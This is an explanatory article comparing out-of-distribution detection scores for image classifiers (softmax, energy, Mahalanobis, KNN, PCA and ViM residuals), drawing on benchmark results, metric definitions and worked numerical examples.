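# Benchmark comparisons of subspace-residual and feature-distance scores for out-of-distribution detection

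## What are the scores, and how do benchmarks compare them?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model learned. An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of its known classes, sometimes with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies a picture of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs.

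Many researchers detect out-of-distribution images without retraining the classifier. They combine the numbers the network computes while making a prediction into a single score for how unfamiliar the image is. Some scores use only the outputs. Others use the internal activations, called features, and measure how far a new feature lies from the features of training images. The residual score measures how far it lies from a low-dimensional subspace that holds most of the variation among the training features. This score relies on training features lying close to the subspace, so a feature far from it suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

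No one kind of score has consistently performed best in tests. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 methods on a common benchmark and found that none performed best on every data set. Definitions matter when reading such comparisons, because several scores with similar names differ only in a centring or scaling step.

### From an image to a decision

A classifier with $C$ classes has two parts. Nearly all of its layers together turn an image $x$ into a feature $h$, a vector of $N$ numbers. $N$ is 2,048 for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 768 for ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. The output layer then computes one number per class, the logit

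$$l_k = w_k^\top h + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and $b_k$ its bias. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{l_k} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. Because $h$ comes from the last layer before the output layer, it goes by the name of penultimate feature.

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each image $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It flags the image as OOD when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. A higher score here means a more anomalous image, but several papers give the same scores with the opposite sign.

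An image should count as OOD if its class is not one the classifier was trained on. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of airplanes, birds, trucks and seven other classes, a picture of an apple is OOD. A blurred dog is still in-distribution for any classifier that has a dog class, even if the blur moves its feature a long way. The standard test covers only new classes. Zhang and colleagues call a change like the blur a covariate shift and test it separately, as full-spectrum detection.

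### Scores computed from the outputs

The oldest and simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, with its sign reversed so that low confidence counts as anomalous:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k .$$

The maximum-logit score skips the softmax, and the energy score pools all the logits:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k l_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{l_k/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. None of the three needs any fitting on training data beyond a possible choice of $T$.

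They are close relatives. At $T=1$ the log-sum-exp of the logits always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\ln C$, so energy and maximum logit usually rank images in much the same way. The softmax probability is the odd one out, since

$$-\ln \max_k p_k = \log \sum_k e^{l_k} - \max_k l_k .$$

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the gaps between logits. An image with logits of 10, 5 and 5 has a top probability of 0.987, and so does one with logits of 5, 0 and 0, but their energies are −10.01 and −5.01. If OOD images tend to produce low logits for every class, energy and maximum logit reflect that, while the softmax probability does not.

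### Distances to the training features

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud in feature space. To fit it, average the training features of each class to get the class means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$. Then subtract from every training feature the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences together. All classes share this matrix. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, measured in units of the within-class spread:

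$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k \, (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k).$$

If $\Sigma$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the expression inside the minimum equals $\sum_i \big(u_i^\top(h-\mu_k)\big)^2/\lambda_i$. A displacement of one unit adds 0.25 to the score along a direction with variance 4, but 100 along a direction with variance 0.01. The Mahalanobis score therefore heavily weights directions in which training features hardly vary, which makes it more similar to the residual than the names suggest.

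Wang and colleagues used only the penultimate feature and estimated the means and the covariance from 200,000 randomly drawn training images with their true labels. An older variant, which Zhang and colleagues list as a separate method, combines distances from several layers.

Two repairs of the Mahalanobis score matter for the comparison with residuals. The relative Mahalanobis score fits one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all training features regardless of class. It then subtracts the distance to that background:

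$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = S_{\text{Maha}}(x) - (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0).$$

A feature that is unusual for the whole training set raises both terms, and the two increases partly cancel. The remaining difference measures how much worse the feature fits the nearest class than the training set as a whole.

The normalised Mahalanobis score, published as Mahalanobis++, applies the Mahalanobis formula to features scaled to unit length, $h/\lVert h\rVert$. It fits the class means and shared covariance on normalised training features and normalises test features the same way, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. The score therefore does not depend on the original feature length, and it has no hyperparameters to tune.

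The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) drops the Gaussian assumption. It keeps the training features themselves, or a sample of them, and returns the distance to the $k$-th closest one:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert .$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored feature to $h$. Fitting the score only requires storing the training features and choosing $k$, but the features take up memory and must be searched at every prediction. Zhang and colleagues add that storing training representations makes privacy attacks possible.

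### Distances to a subspace

A subspace score involves neither class means nor neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the plainest version. Compute the mean $\mu$ of all training features and their covariance, keep the $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $U$, and measure what a projection onto their span leaves over:

$$S_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \lVert (I - UU^\top)(h-\mu) \rVert .$$

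This is the PCA reconstruction error. Suppose features have three coordinates and mean zero, and training features vary widely in the first two coordinates and barely in the third. With $D=2$, the error ignores distance within the subspace, so the feature (3, 4, 0.2) has an error of only 0.2. The feature (1, 1, 2) has an error of 2, although it lies much closer to the mean.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe two variants. One divides the reconstruction error by the length of the feature, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from the subspace. The other, kernel PCA, scales features to unit length, then uses a Gaussian kernel to measure the reconstruction error in a curved space, so the training features need not lie near a flat plane.

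The residual of Wang and colleagues differs from the PCA error in where it puts the origin. They looked for the point at which all logits would be zero and shifted the feature space there:

$$o = -(W^\top)^+ b, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad l = W^\top (h-o),$$

where $W$ holds the class weight vectors as columns, $b$ collects the biases, and the superscript $+$ marks the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one. The shift absorbs the bias into the coordinates. It does so exactly when the class weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many feature dimensions as classes. On a ViT with 768 dimensions and 1,000 classes the pseudoinverse gives only a least-squares fit, but this does little harm, because the logits themselves still come from the original output layer.

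The remaining steps run as follows. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix $X$ and take the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace; put the other $N-D$ into a matrix $R$. The residual score is the length of the part that falls into those leftover directions:

$$S_{\text{res}}(x) = \lVert R^\top (h-o) \rVert .$$

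Since $X^\top X$ is not centred on the mean, the offset between $\mu$ and $o$ acts like one more direction of variation. If the offset is large, one of the top eigenvectors will normally align with it, and the residual and the PCA error should be nearly the same. They can differ when the offset or $D$ is small, so benchmarks that list both are testing two slightly different detectors.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits. Wang and colleagues rescale the residual so that it has the typical size of a logit,

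$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k l_k(x_i)}{\sum_i S_{\text{res}}(x_i)},$$

with both sums running over a sample of training images. They then append $\alpha S_{\text{res}}(x)$ to the $C$ real logits as the logit of an imaginary extra class, "none of these". The ViM score is the softmax probability of that class. Applying the increasing function $t(p) = -\ln(1/p - 1)$ leaves the ranking of images unchanged and gives a more telling form:

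$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha \, S_{\text{res}}(x) - \ln \sum_k e^{l_k}.$$

The second term is the energy score at $T=1$, so ViM is a scaled residual plus energy, with a weight computed in advance from the training data. As an invented example, if the largest logit averages 12 over the training sample and the residual averages 4, then $\alpha = 3$. A new image with a residual of 6 and a log-sum-exp of 10 scores $3 \times 6 - 10 = 8$. Ordinary training images score near zero, which the original softmax form converts to a "probability" of about one half, so its output is not a calibrated probability of being OOD.

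Wang and colleagues set the dimension $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 feature dimensions and to 512 for the rest. This leaves 1,048 directions for the residual with 2,048-dimensional features and 256 with 768-dimensional ones. They regard the number of classes as the natural choice of $D$, and for networks with fewer dimensions than classes they suggest a value between $N/3$ and $2N/3$. ViM's accuracy changed little when they varied $D$ over a wide range on one convolutional network and one transformer. But ViM also includes an energy term that does not depend on $D$, so the residual alone may well be more sensitive to $D$.

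Subspace scores are fast to compute. With features already extracted, Wang and colleagues scored the 17,632 images of their OpenImage-O test set in 1.5 seconds with ViM and 1.7 seconds with the residual. The Mahalanobis score took 2,135 seconds, since it computes a separate distance to each of 1,000 class means. Part of that gap probably comes from the implementation, because multiplying all features once by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the Mahalanobis distances into ordinary Euclidean ones, which are far faster to compute.

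### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors, researchers score in-distribution test images and OOD images, then measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The two main measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution image. It needs no threshold, and guessing gives 50%. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) gives the common definition of FPR95, which is the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. A lower FPR95 is better.

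In an example with 20 in-distribution and 20 out-of-distribution (OOD) images, 19 of the in-distribution images have the scores 1 through 19, and the other is an outlier that scores 30. Twelve of the OOD images score 25, seven score 10.5 and one scores 4.5.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image in which the OOD image has the higher score. Each of the twelve OOD images scores higher than 19 in-distribution images, each of the seven scores higher than 10, and the last scores higher than 4. That makes 228 + 70 + 4 = 302 of 400 pairs, an AUROC of 75.5%.

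For FPR95, the threshold is 20, so the detector accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution images (95%) and rejects the other one. It also accepts the 8 of 20 OOD images that score below 20, so FPR95 is 40%.

Papers define the second measure, FPR@95, differently. Wang and colleagues use the common definition, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class. Their FPR@95 is therefore the share of in-distribution images rejected at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images takes a threshold of 10.5. Ten in-distribution images score above that, so FPR@95 is 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

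### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had been testing on different data sets, and some had tuned their methods on the same OOD images on which they later reported results. The standard benchmark has four in-distribution sets.

| In-distribution set | Near-shift test sets | Far-shift test sets | OOD images for validation | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
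| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-T |

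ImageNet-1K is the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes that needs less computing. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD data by content. Near-shift images show distinct objects, as CIFAR images do, while far-shift images show digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures or whole scenes, which differ from CIFAR images in low-level statistics as well as in meaning. Each near group includes a set from the same source as the in-distribution data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so moving from one to the other changes the classes and very little else.

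ImageNet covers so many kinds of object that sorting test sets by meaning does not work, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The near group contains the two difficult sets, SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The far group contains species photographs from iNaturalist, along with Textures and OpenImage-O. This grouping makes it partly true by construction that near shift is harder on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide some independent support for the grouping. They grouped OOD sets by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With two of the three CLIP encoders they tried, the near group for ImageNet was again exactly SSB-hard and NINCO.

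The benchmark keeps validation data apart from test data. It uses 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for validation. The OOD validation images come from classes that the OOD test sets do not contain. For scores with adjustable settings, such as the $k$ of KNN, the software tries several values and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. The OOD validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, a near-shift source, for the CIFAR sets, and from OpenImage-O, a far-shift source, for ImageNet. A score with many settings could therefore be fitted to near shift in the CIFAR results and to far shift in the ImageNet results.

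Zhang and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 network three times, for 100 epochs with the standard cross-entropy loss, and report the average. For ImageNet-1K they used pretrained networks from torchvision, so those results rest on one network per architecture. The main results table uses the ResNet-50. Its near and far figures are unweighted averages over the test sets in each group, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite having an eighth as many images.

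### What the benchmarks reveal about the residual alone

The main OpenOOD v1.5 table includes the maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM, but not the residual or the PCA reconstruction error, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about residuals. Since ViM is energy plus a scaled residual, the difference between the ViM and energy entries on the same network gives some indication of what the residual contributed. ViM's own AUROC can be a poor guide, because it can be high even when the residual alone performs worse than energy. On BiT, a convolutional network of the ResNet family, Wang and colleagues measured AUROCs against iNaturalist images of 89.3% for ViM, 84.5% for energy and 76.8% for the residual alone.

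Wang and colleagues are among the groups that report the residual by itself. They tested it on six ImageNet-1K classifiers, three convolutional and three transformers, against four OOD sets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images chosen to fool detectors, and Zhang and colleagues object to it because its makers selected the images using the maximum softmax probability of a ResNet-50. An average over the four sets probably makes feature scores look somewhat better than they should.

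Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the residual, the PCA error and its kernel version, each on its own. Their main study covers VGG-13 (an older convolutional network) and a fine-tuned ViT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 coarse classes, and Tiny ImageNet. A further study covers 47 ImageNet classifiers. They reproduced OpenOOD v1.5's AUROC for the maximum softmax probability and for energy to within 1.3 points on the one ResNet-50 the two benchmarks share, so the benchmarks seem to measure the same thing where they overlap.

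Their protocol differs in ways that affect the ranking of families. They tune every score on in-distribution data only, and they sort the CIFAR-scale OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by CLIP distance. Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, which adds up the risk of accepting a misclassified or OOD input as the detector accepts more inputs; lower is better. They report a "top clique", a set of scores that are not statistically distinguishable from the best. They compare OOD images only with in-distribution images that the network classified correctly. This probably helps logit scores, because the OpenOOD ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly a quarter of its in-distribution test images, many of them presumably with low confidence, and under the OpenOOD rules each one that a logit score flags counts against it.

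None of the three benchmarks compares the residual score with KNN or the relative Mahalanobis score. Wang and colleagues tested neither of those two, nor did Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, while Zhang and colleagues tested both but left out the residual. Ranking the residual against either one therefore requires a third score that two benchmarks share, usually ViM, energy or the plain Mahalanobis score, and the result also reflects every difference between those benchmarks in networks, test images and tuning.

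## Why do residual, distance and logit scores disagree about the same input?

Residual, distance and logit scores can disagree because they weight directions in feature space differently. The residual responds only to directions in which training features hardly vary, and the logits respond only to directions that the classifier uses. The Mahalanobis distance responds to every direction, but it gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary less. An unusual input may therefore have an abnormal score under one method and a normal score under another.

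### The scores as sums over directions

The squared residual resembles the Mahalanobis sum over eigenvectors, but it has fewer terms and no weights:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big(u_i^\top (h-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad S_{\text{res}}(x)^2 = \sum_{i=D+1}^{N} \big(v_i^\top (h-o)\big)^2 .$$

The $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the within-class covariance, and the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The residual discards the first $D$ coordinates, and with them most of the information about which class the feature resembles. It measures from one fixed point $o$ instead of from the class means. It also ignores the variances of the remaining coordinates, so a displacement of 0.5 counts the same whether training features typically vary by 0.3 or by 0.01 in that direction.

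The two sums also use different directions. The Mahalanobis score takes its directions from the within-class covariance, which describes spread around the class means, while the residual uses $X^\top X$, which also includes the gaps between the means. If the classes are far apart along some direction but each class varies little along it, the Mahalanobis score gives that direction a heavy weight because $\lambda_i$ is small. The residual excludes the same direction because the gaps between classes put it in the principal subspace.

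The Mahalanobis score uses all $N$ coordinates of the feature but not the classifier's weights. It penalises a departure from the class mean equally in either direction, even if moving in one direction makes the classifier more certain. Logit scores do use the weights, because each logit is a weighted sum of the feature's coordinates, but a change to the feature that alters none of these sums has no effect on any logit score.

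### A worked example

In a simple example, the features are three-dimensional and there are two equally common Gaussian classes, with means (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0) and within-class variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 along the three coordinates. The logits are $4x$ and $-4x$, where $x$ is the first coordinate. No classifier can do better on these two classes, because the difference between the logits, $8x$, is exactly the log-odds given by Bayes' rule.

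Across both classes, the variances of the three coordinates are 17, 1 and 0.01. With $D=2$, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and the residual is the absolute value of the third. The biases are zero and the overall mean is the origin, so the residual equals the PCA error.

The table gives the scores of four inputs and the threshold at which each detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Scores above the threshold are in bold. The KNN scores are rough estimates for 1,000 stored features per class and $k=10$.

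| Feature | Residual | Mahalanobis | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Threshold* | 0.20 | 7.8 | −9.4 | 0.6 |
| (4, 0, 0.6) | **0.6** | **36** | −16.0 | 0.55 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | **16** | **−0.7** | **1.6** |
| (4, 5, 0) | 0 | **25** | −16.0 | **2.8** |
| (8, 0, 0) | 0 | **16** | −32.0 | **1.9** |

The feature (4, 0, 0.6) differs from a class mean only in the third coordinate, by 0.6, or six standard deviations. The residual is 0.6 and the Mahalanobis score is $0.6^2/0.01 = 36$, so both detect the difference. The logits are 16 and −16, the same as at the class mean, so every logit score misses it.

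At (0, 0, 0), halfway between the classes, the residual is zero. The Mahalanobis score is $4^2/1 = 16$ from either mean. Both logits are zero, which gives a softmax probability of 50% for each class, so the logit scores flag this input too.

The feature (4, 5, 0) is five standard deviations from its class mean in the second coordinate. That coordinate lies inside the principal subspace, so it doesn't affect the residual score, and the classifier gives it zero weight, so it doesn't affect the logit score either. Only the Mahalanobis score, which is $5^2/1 = 25$, reflects this deviation.

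Now suppose (8, 0, 0) comes from an unusually clear picture of the first class. The logits are 32 and −32, so the classifier is even more confident than at the class mean, and the residual is zero. The Mahalanobis score is $(8-4)^2/1 = 16$, the same as for the ambiguous point at the origin, and only this score raises a false alarm. If the class were Gaussian, only about one input in 900 would score that high, and flagging it would be reasonable. But *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) argues that real features are not Gaussian. A classifier compares a feature with each class by an inner product, so the features of a class tend to spread along a ray from the origin. The paper illustrates this with a network that has two-dimensional final features and was trained on handwritten digits.

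KNN would flag (0, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0), because few stored features lie near them, and it would also raise the false alarm at (8, 0, 0). At (4, 0, 0.6) it is close to undecided. Euclidean distance does not account for 0.6 being a long way in the third coordinate, and gaps of that size are common at the edge of each cloud. With ten times as many stored features, KNN would flag this point, with a score of roughly 0.4 against a threshold of roughly 0.25. KNN implementations often scale features to length one first, as Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) describe in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. After scaling, (8, 0, 0) coincides with the class mean and the false alarm disappears.

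ViM flags only (4, 0, 0.6) here, even though it combines the residual with the energy. The largest logit averages 16 on training features and the residual averages 0.08, so $\alpha$ is about 200. Ordinary residuals between 0 and 0.2 therefore move the ViM score by up to 40 points, which hides the 15-point energy gap between the origin and a class mean. This case is extreme because the residual has only one direction. With hundreds of residual directions, the fluctuations of ordinary features should partly average out.

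### Feature changes that leave every logit unchanged

The step from (4, 0, 0) to (4, 5, 0) lies in the null space of the classifier's weights, the set of vectors $z$ for which $W^\top z = 0$. For any such $z$ and any number $t$,

$$W^\top (h + t z) + b = W^\top h + b .$$

The feature can move any distance along $z$ without changing any logit. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that this is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the input alters the output.

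The size of the null space depends on the architecture. The rank of $W$ cannot exceed the number of classes, so a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions, more than half of its feature space. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, a full-rank $W$ has no null space. Even then, a large step along some feature directions may barely change the logits.

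Cook and colleagues turned the idea into a score, the share of a feature's length that lies outside the null space. They tested it by training small networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other five as unknown, for all 252 possible splits. The score beat several general-purpose outlier detectors but lost to nearest neighbours. The test was unusual because the features came from a larger network that had learned all ten classes. Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of score on BiT, a better-known classifier, and measured an AUROC of 95.5% with Textures as the unknown data.

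The null space contains directions that the classifier does not use, whereas the residual measures directions in which training features do not vary. In the worked example, the null space covers the second and third coordinates and the residual covers only the third, so both the residual and the logits miss (4, 5, 0). A real network need not have any direction that both miss. With 2,048 features, a principal subspace of 1,000 dimensions and a null space of 1,048 can intersect only at the origin.

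In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, Zöngür and colleagues found a clear mismatch between how much weight the classifier gives a feature direction and how much training features vary along it. They looked at the direction that raises all logits equally. Moving along it changes the energy and maximum logit but not the softmax probabilities. This direction is almost identical to the one the classifier gives the least non-zero weight. Yet training features vary a great deal along it, and it aligns most strongly with the top principal component, so PCA puts it in the principal subspace.

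One test of whether this matters used only the leftover part of each feature and measured its cosine similarity to the leftover parts of training features. With the top 512 principal components removed, the average AUROC on OpenOOD's far-shift sets was 71.6%. Forcing the softmax-invariant direction into the leftover part raised it to 90.6%, and using the null space instead of the PCA leftovers raised it to 92.2%. On the near-shift sets the three figures were much closer, at 64.1%, 65.7% and 66.4%. This test measured the angle of the leftover part, whereas the residual score measures its length, so the residual score might not improve as much.

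A related test helps explain why logit and feature scores can rank differently on near and far shift. Zöngür and colleagues split the same network's features into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that barely does. On far shift, cosine similarity reached 92.7% with the part that barely affects the logits and 76.3% with the part that strongly affects them. On near shift, the order reversed, with 67.5% for the first and 70.2% for the second. The reversal would make sense if an image that resembles a training class differs from it mainly in the properties that separate one class from another.

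### Distant features with no reconstruction error

The PCA error can also be zero for a feature arbitrarily far from all training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, give a proof that builds on work from 1988, and a slightly shorter version runs as follows. Take any vector $c$ of $D$ numbers and set $a = \mu + Uc$, where the columns of $U$ are the orthonormal directions that span the principal subspace. Because $U^\top U = I$,

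$$(I - UU^\top)(a-\mu) = Uc - U(U^\top U)c = Uc - Uc = 0 .$$

So the error at $a$ is zero for every $c$. Let $B$ be the largest distance from $\mu$ to any training feature. The point $a$ lies at distance $\lVert Uc\rVert = \lVert c\rVert$ from $\mu$, so by the triangle inequality its distance to every training feature is at least $\lVert c\rVert - B$. If $\lVert c\rVert > B+\delta$, then $a$ is farther than $\delta$ from all of them.

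The same argument applies to the residual of Wang and colleagues, with $o$ in place of $\mu$. In the worked example, the feature (4, 1000, 0) has a residual of zero and a Mahalanobis score of one million. Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to linear autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The proof still holds because a fully trained linear autoencoder recovers the same subspace as PCA.

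The proof shows that such points exist in feature space, but there may be no photograph that produces one. Many networks cannot output negative activations, for instance, which rules out large parts of the subspace. In practice, the important factor is how close real OOD images come to the subspace, and this varies between data sets. On BiT, Wang and colleagues measured an average residual of 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for Textures. They suggest that iNaturalist's species photographs differ from the training classes in fine details, which a score that ignores classes cannot detect.

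### Which directions carry the Mahalanobis signal?

Kamoi and Kobayashi studied why the Mahalanobis score works even though it implausibly assumes one shared covariance. They trained a ResNet with 512-dimensional features on CIFAR-10, used SVHN as OOD data, and computed the sum over directions with some terms left out.

| Score, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
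| Directions 1–9 only (about 70% of the variance) | 88.09% |
| Directions 10–512 only | 94.05% |
| Single Gaussian for all classes, all directions | 93.92% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33% |

The Mahalanobis score worked just as well without the top nine principal components, so it got most of its power from the kind of direction that the residual measures. The remaining 503 components are nearly useless for classification. A simple classifier reached only 20.5% accuracy from them, when guessing would give 10%, but it reached 94.1% from the top nine, as high as from all 512. A single Gaussian for all classes also did just as well, so class information did not help. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts this single-Gaussian distance, so it should lose much of the signal on a test like this one.

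This is good evidence that Mahalanobis and logit scores use different information, but it comes from one network and an easy far-OOD shift. The top nine directions also give an AUROC of 88%, which is far above chance. The low-variance terms kept their Mahalanobis weights, so we can't tell from this experiment how well an unweighted residual would have done.

Combining the scores should help if they are complementary, and sometimes it does. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a softmax score that uses temperature scaling and a small perturbation of the image, to a Mahalanobis detector that pools several layers. They fitted the combination on SVHN and tested it on Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, AUROC rose from 87.8% to 98.3% on a ResNet. With CIFAR-100, adding ODIN to the single-Gaussian version lowered AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%, which suggests that a combination fitted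 to one kind of OOD data can transfer badly to another.

Kamoi and Kobayashi themselves found exceptions to the pattern in networks trained to place images of the same class close together. They used one set of handwritten characters as in-distribution data and another as OOD data. On one such network, plain Euclidean distance beat the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis score by 84.7% to 80.3%. On an ordinary classifier with the same data, Euclidean distance reached only 47.5%, compared with 80.7% for Mahalanobis.

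In newer networks, the directions that carry the OOD signal vary widely between models. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed FPR95 on ImageNet-1K with only the first $K$ or only the last $K$ directions. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best mainly on its low-variance directions. Some other models came close to their best with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A large average gap between in-distribution and OOD scores along many directions did not guarantee a low FPR95, because the two groups can still overlap if their scores are widely spread.

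Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) argue in *ReMaD* for discarding the low-variance directions, because a general-purpose image encoder leaves many directions unused when it processes a new data set. The estimated variances of these directions are close to zero, so dividing by them magnifies noise. ReMaD keeps only the directions that account for 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, depending on how quickly the variances fall off. On three CLIP-type encoders and four in-distribution sets, it beat both the full Mahalanobis score and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 near-shift and far-shift averages.

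In the worked example, ReMaD would drop the third coordinate, which is exactly what the residual measures, and give (4, 0, 0.6) a score of zero. The transformer tested by Janiak and colleagues had no fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, yet its low-variance directions worked best. This counts against reconciling ReMaD with the CIFAR-10 result by supposing that low-variance directions are informative only in a network trained on the in-distribution classes. Whether these directions hold signal or noise seems to need measuring for each model.

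### Why the plain PCA error can fail

Even if the low-variance directions are informative, the PCA error may not separate the two groups. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed it on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 with 256 of the 2,048 dimensions kept. The errors of ImageNet images largely overlapped with those of images from iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places. To find out why, they wrote the error as a product:

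$$S_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \lVert h-\mu \rVert \, \sin\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the centred feature $h-\mu$ and its projection onto the subspace. In-distribution features did have smaller angles, as the method assumes. But they were also longer, and the two effects worked against each other. A centred feature of length 20 with a sine of 0.5 has an error of 10, and so does one of length 16 with a sine of 0.625.

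The difference in length was modest on these data. Guan and colleagues modelled each component of the features with a skewed distribution and estimated a mean squared length of at least 393 for ImageNet and at most 334 for Places. Typical lengths are about 19.8 and 18.3, so the sine for a Places image must be about 8% larger to produce the same error as an ImageNet image. For Textures the upper bound was 388, so the smallest difference in length that the bounds allow is less than 1%. Guan and colleagues did not explain why OOD features vary less.

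Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the centring step instead. OOD features often have a different typical length and so a different mean, and subtracting the training mean leaves them off-centre. This seems the weaker explanation. If OOD features have mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{out}}$, and the columns of $R$ are the leftover directions, the expected squared error is

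$$\lVert R^\top(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu)\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(R^\top \Sigma_{\text{out}} R\big).$$

The offset between the means can only increase this or leave it unchanged, but a smaller spread, which Guan and colleagues observed, can reduce it.

Both groups remove the influence of length, whatever its cause. Fang and colleagues scale features to length one before applying their kernel, and Guan and colleagues divide the error by $\lVert h\rVert$. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that length disturbs the Mahalanobis score as well. Dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ helped, but Guan and colleagues still describe the separation as weak and recommend combining the new error $r$ with another score, for example by multiplying the log-sum-exp of the logits (the energy score) by $1-r$. On the ResNet-50, this raised the average AUROC from 86.2% for energy alone to 88.8%. Most of the gain came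 from Textures, which rose from 86.0% to 92.6%, while Places rose only from 82.9% to 84.0%.

The plain error sometimes works well. The residual of Wang and colleagues, for example, reached an AUROC of 97.7% against Textures on BiT. They kept 1,000 dimensions, while Guan and colleagues kept 256. The 256-dimensional subspace left out about a tenth of the training variance, so ordinary differences between in-distribution images added more to the error. This probably explains part of the gap between the two results, although the networks also differed.

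## On convolutional networks, which scores win on near and on far shift?

On convolutional networks, scores based on a subspace or on stored neighbours do best on far shift, though much of the residual score's success there comes from a single test set, Textures. On near shift, these scores rarely beat the maximum softmax probability by much, and adding a residual to a logit score usually makes it worse. The best results on ImageNet-1K come from energy scores computed on altered features.

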